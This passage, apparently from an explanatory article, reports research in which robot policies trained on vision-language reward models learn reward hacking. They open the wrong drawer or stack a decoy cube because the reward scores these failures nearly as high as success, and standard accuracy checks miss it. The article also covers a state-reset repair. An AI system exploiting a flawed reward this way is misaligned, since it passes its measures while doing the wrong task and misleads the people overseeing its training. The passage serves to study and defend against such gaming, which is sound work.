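Vision-language models, which process images and text together, can now replace the raters. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes one trained on over a million recordings of robots and people. Given video frames and a written instruction, it estimates how far the task has progressed and the probability that it is complete. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) describes models that score a whole attempt from 1 to 5, the larger of which is RoboReward-8B. These models are appealing because rewards written as code usually need object state that is hard to obtain outside a simulator.

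Both teams tried to make the score depend on the instruction. Liang and colleagues trained Robometer to predict no progress when a video of one task was paired with the instruction for another. Lee and colleagues created examples of failure by replacing the instructions for successful videos with wrong or nearly right ones.

### Opening the wrong drawer

*CriticHack* tested what happens when a policy trains on these scores. A simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm, with the upper drawer already partly open. The paper labelled each attempt from the simulator's joint and contact states, which the reward models never received. An attempt counted as a "wrong-object failure" if it left the task undone and pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out.

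The starting policy, learned from demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Each training run then adjusted the policy over 5,040 attempts with a single reward. For Robometer, the reward was its success probability at the last of eight frames. Control runs used the simulator's completion signal, which depends only on how far the middle drawer is open. The team tested every policy from the same 512 starting conditions.

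| Reward used in training | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |

After training, Robometer's policies succeeded in about 27% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 25%. Both rates rose in all five Robometer runs. The 1.6-point rise under the completion signal is well within its 3.6-point margin of error, but the 9.2-point gap between the two rewards exceeds its margin of 3.8. Both rewards were used with the same starting policy, task and training method, so the difference in reward probably caused the gap.

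The team then ran the simulation-trained policies on a physical Franka Research 3 arm, with 120 trials for each condition. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% under the starting policy to 24.2% after Robometer training, but only to 10.0% after training on the completion signal. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the completion signal. The 14.2-point gap in wrong-object failures between the two trained policies could plausibly be from 4 to 25 points, so the physical trials are better evidence of the gap's direction than of its size.

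The partly open upper drawer may have made wrong-object failures unusually likely in this scene. But these failures also increased in 11 of 20 separate training runs, which covered two tasks and two visual rewards.

### Why the usual checks passed

Robometer scored successes above failures, and success rose during training. Someone would normally check both before trusting a visual reward.

The usual measure of how well a reward separates successes from failures is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer's value was 0.850. When *CriticHack* split the failures by type, the value was 0.914 for successes against all failures except wrong-object ones, but only 0.539 against wrong-object failures.

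The overall figure is an average of the other two, weighted by the number of failures of each kind. The starting policy failed 424 times, and 72 of those failures (17%) were wrong-object failures, so

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850

Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall value would still have been about .76, because little happened in most failed attempts, and these are easy to tell from an open drawer.

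Lee and colleagues found that more accurate reward models led to better policies on three simulated tasks, with a correlation of 0.83. They concluded that accuracy on held-out attempts is an effective guide to how well a reward model will work in training. The drawer results are consistent with that finding, since success rose, but a correlation with success can't be used to predict which failures will also become more common.

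*CriticHack* traced the error by rescoring recorded attempts under different instructions. Nearly every score collapsed when the instruction was "pick up the cup", so Robometer's scores depended on the kind of task. When the instruction was "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer averaged .747, compared with .602 for attempts that had opened the top one. The scores depended on whether the arm opened a drawer, but hardly on which drawer the instruction named.

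The team recommends training reward models on videos in which the robot performs the right action on another object in the same scene. Some of Lee and colleagues' altered instructions may already create similar examples, yet RoboReward-8B made the same error.

### Which outcomes grow

The team's explanation begins with a policy that raises its reward while paying a penalty for moving away from its starting behaviour. If *r* is the reward for an attempt and *β* sets the strength of the penalty, the best such policy changes the frequency of each kind of attempt according to

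new frequency ∝ old frequency × e^(*r*/*β*)

Robometer's average score was .64 for successes, .61 for wrong-object failures and .32 over all attempts, which implies about .18 for the other failures. The next table applies the formula with *β* = 1, using each group's average score for every attempt in that group.

| Outcome | Average score | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | .64 | 17% | 23% |
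| Wrong-object failure | .61 | 14% | 18% |
| Other failure | .18 | 69% | 58% |

Wrong-object failures become more common because they score well above the attempts they replace, even though they score slightly below successes. When *β* is large, the policy can change only slightly, and an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward is higher than the average for the alternatives.

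When the team set *β* to match the reward the Robometer policies gained, the formula predicted a rise of 7.2 points in wrong-object failures. The measured rise over eight runs was 10.2 points. The formula can only reweight behaviour the starting policy already showed, whereas real training also produces new behaviour.

Harder optimization can also lower success. In a restricted version of the experiment, training could only choose among 24 fixed noise patterns to feed into a frozen policy. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts and successes fell from 12 to 4, a drop that anyone monitoring success would have noticed.

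The rule uses only the starting policy's attempts, so the team could predict the results before training. They tested this on a task in which the arm had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so when it stacked the decoy, it usually did so instead of stacking the red cube. The relevant comparison was therefore between the score for stacking the decoy and the score for stacking the red cube.

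| Target's position | Decoy | Prediction | Wrong-object stacks before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nearly the same red | Increase | 20% → 69% |
| Second | Nearly the same red | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| First | Nearly the same red, or blue | No increase | 18% → 0% |

With the similar decoy, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with whichever cube started in the second position. When that cube was the decoy, wrong stacks averaged .67 and correct ones .55, and training favoured the wrong stacks. When the cubes were swapped, correct stacks scored higher and success rose to 88%. That success rate is weak evidence that Robometer could identify the right cube, because the right cube now started in the position that earned higher scores.

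The rule matched the direction of change in all nine of the team's main studies, and the team predicted seven of those results before training. But the studies cover only two tasks, and using the rule requires knowing which behaviours replace one another. In the second placement, decoy stacks averaged .52 and all attempts averaged .34. Comparing decoy stacks with all attempts, as in the drawer task, would have predicted more wrong stacks, but they disappeared.

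### Putting the other drawers back

The team fixed the reward by changing the images that Robometer scored. After each attempt, a program copied the simulator's state, returned every object the instruction didn't name to its starting position in the copy, and rendered the eight frames again. For example, if the arm had pulled out the upper drawer and the instruction didn't name it, the new frames showed that drawer where it had started.

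With the repaired reward, the average score of a wrong-object failure fell from .61 to .19, below the new overall average of .27. Training on this reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, close to the results with the completion signal. In the stacking placement where wrong stacks had reached 69%, wrong stacks fell to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical arm, wrong-object failures were 10.8%, compared with 24.2% for the original Robometer policies.

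Rendering the frames again without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from the reset. A simpler rule cancelled the reward if any unnamed object moved more than 1 mm. Training on this rule cut the policy's successes from 88 to 25. In 85 of the original 88, the policy had nudged another drawer more than 1 mm.

The repair needs no labels, but it needs object state, because a program can't put a drawer back without its original position. The repair also hides side effects. If the arm opened the middle drawer and knocked over a vase that wasn't in the instruction, the vase would be upright again in the frames Robometer scored.

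### Why the completion signal held up

The control in the drawer experiment was itself an object-state reward. If *d* is how far the middle drawer is open at the end of the attempt, the reward is

min(*d* / 54 mm, 1)

with a minimum of zero. This has the same weakness in principle as the Lego bonus, since it is based on one measurement and ignores everything else. It worked better because a drawer can only slide in and out, whereas a brick can also turn over. The middle drawer's position reaches 54 mm only if that drawer is open. The formula also uses that drawer's own joint, so nothing has to work out from a picture which drawer the instruction means. A programmer could still have entered the wrong joint, much as someone chose the wrong reference point on the brick.

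The designers also had a starting policy that succeeded about one time in six, so unlike Popov and colleagues, they didn't need bonuses for reaching or gripping.

The wrong-object figures are better evidence than the success figures, because the success test uses the same measurement as the completion signal. The wrong-object figures depend on the upper drawer, which the reward ignored.

*RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares one successful and one failed attempt at folding cloth. When the same reward rule was applied to several visual reward models, the failed attempt received 88% as much reward as the successful one under Robometer and 50% as much under the paper's own model. Cloth is harder to measure than a drawer because no single position or angle shows whether it is folded, so replacing the camera reward with object state would bring back the problem of choosing what to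 measure.

### Judging an episode and judging a policy

The proxy-outcome test classifies each drawer attempt clearly. An attempt belongs in the same cell of the two-by-two table as the Lego flip if Robometer gives it a high score but the middle drawer is shut and the upper one is further out. The trained policy as a whole is harder to classify, because roughly 27% of its attempts succeed, 25% fail by acting on the wrong object, and 48% fail in other ways.

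Average success can rise while a policy games the reward, so it doesn't reveal the gaming. The team trained a second starting policy with Robometer and compared its attempts from identical starting conditions before and after training. Of the attempts that had been ordinary failures, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only the first change affects average success, because the second replaces one kind of failure with another.

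The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 14.1% of attempts before it had received any reward from Robometer, so a count of wrong-object failures isn't enough to show that Robometer caused gaming. That claim depends on the increase over the starting rate, and on the control runs, which showed no comparable increase. One recording is enough to judge an episode, but supporting this claim about a policy requires hundreds of attempts, several training runs and a second reward for comparison.

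Showing that a reward is hackable under the formal definition from Skalse and colleagues also requires comparing the right pair of policies. With success rate as the true reward, comparing the Robometer policies with the starting policy shows no problem, because training raised both the Robometer score and the success rate. But the Robometer policies also had higher Robometer scores than the policies trained on the completion signal, while succeeding 4.5 points less often over eight runs each, so the reward meets the definition of hackable.

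Some of the successes are also doubtful, because an attempt that opened both drawers counted as a success. Over the eight Robometer runs, about half of the 10-point gain came from attempts that also pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. With the completion signal, such attempts accounted for about a quarter of a 14.5-point gain. Someone who wanted only the middle drawer open could recount the successes from the recorded joint positions without rerunning the experiment.

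Whether the Robometer policy is better than the one it started from depends on the cost of opening the wrong drawer. Suppose a success is worth 1 and a wrong-object failure costs *c*. In the five main simulated runs, training changed the average value of an attempt by

0.102 − 0.109 *c*

which is negative once *c* exceeds about 0.94. On the physical arm, success rose by 6.7 points, with a wide margin of error, and wrong-object failures by 15.8. There, training made the policy worse if opening the wrong drawer costs more than about 0.42 of what a success is worth.
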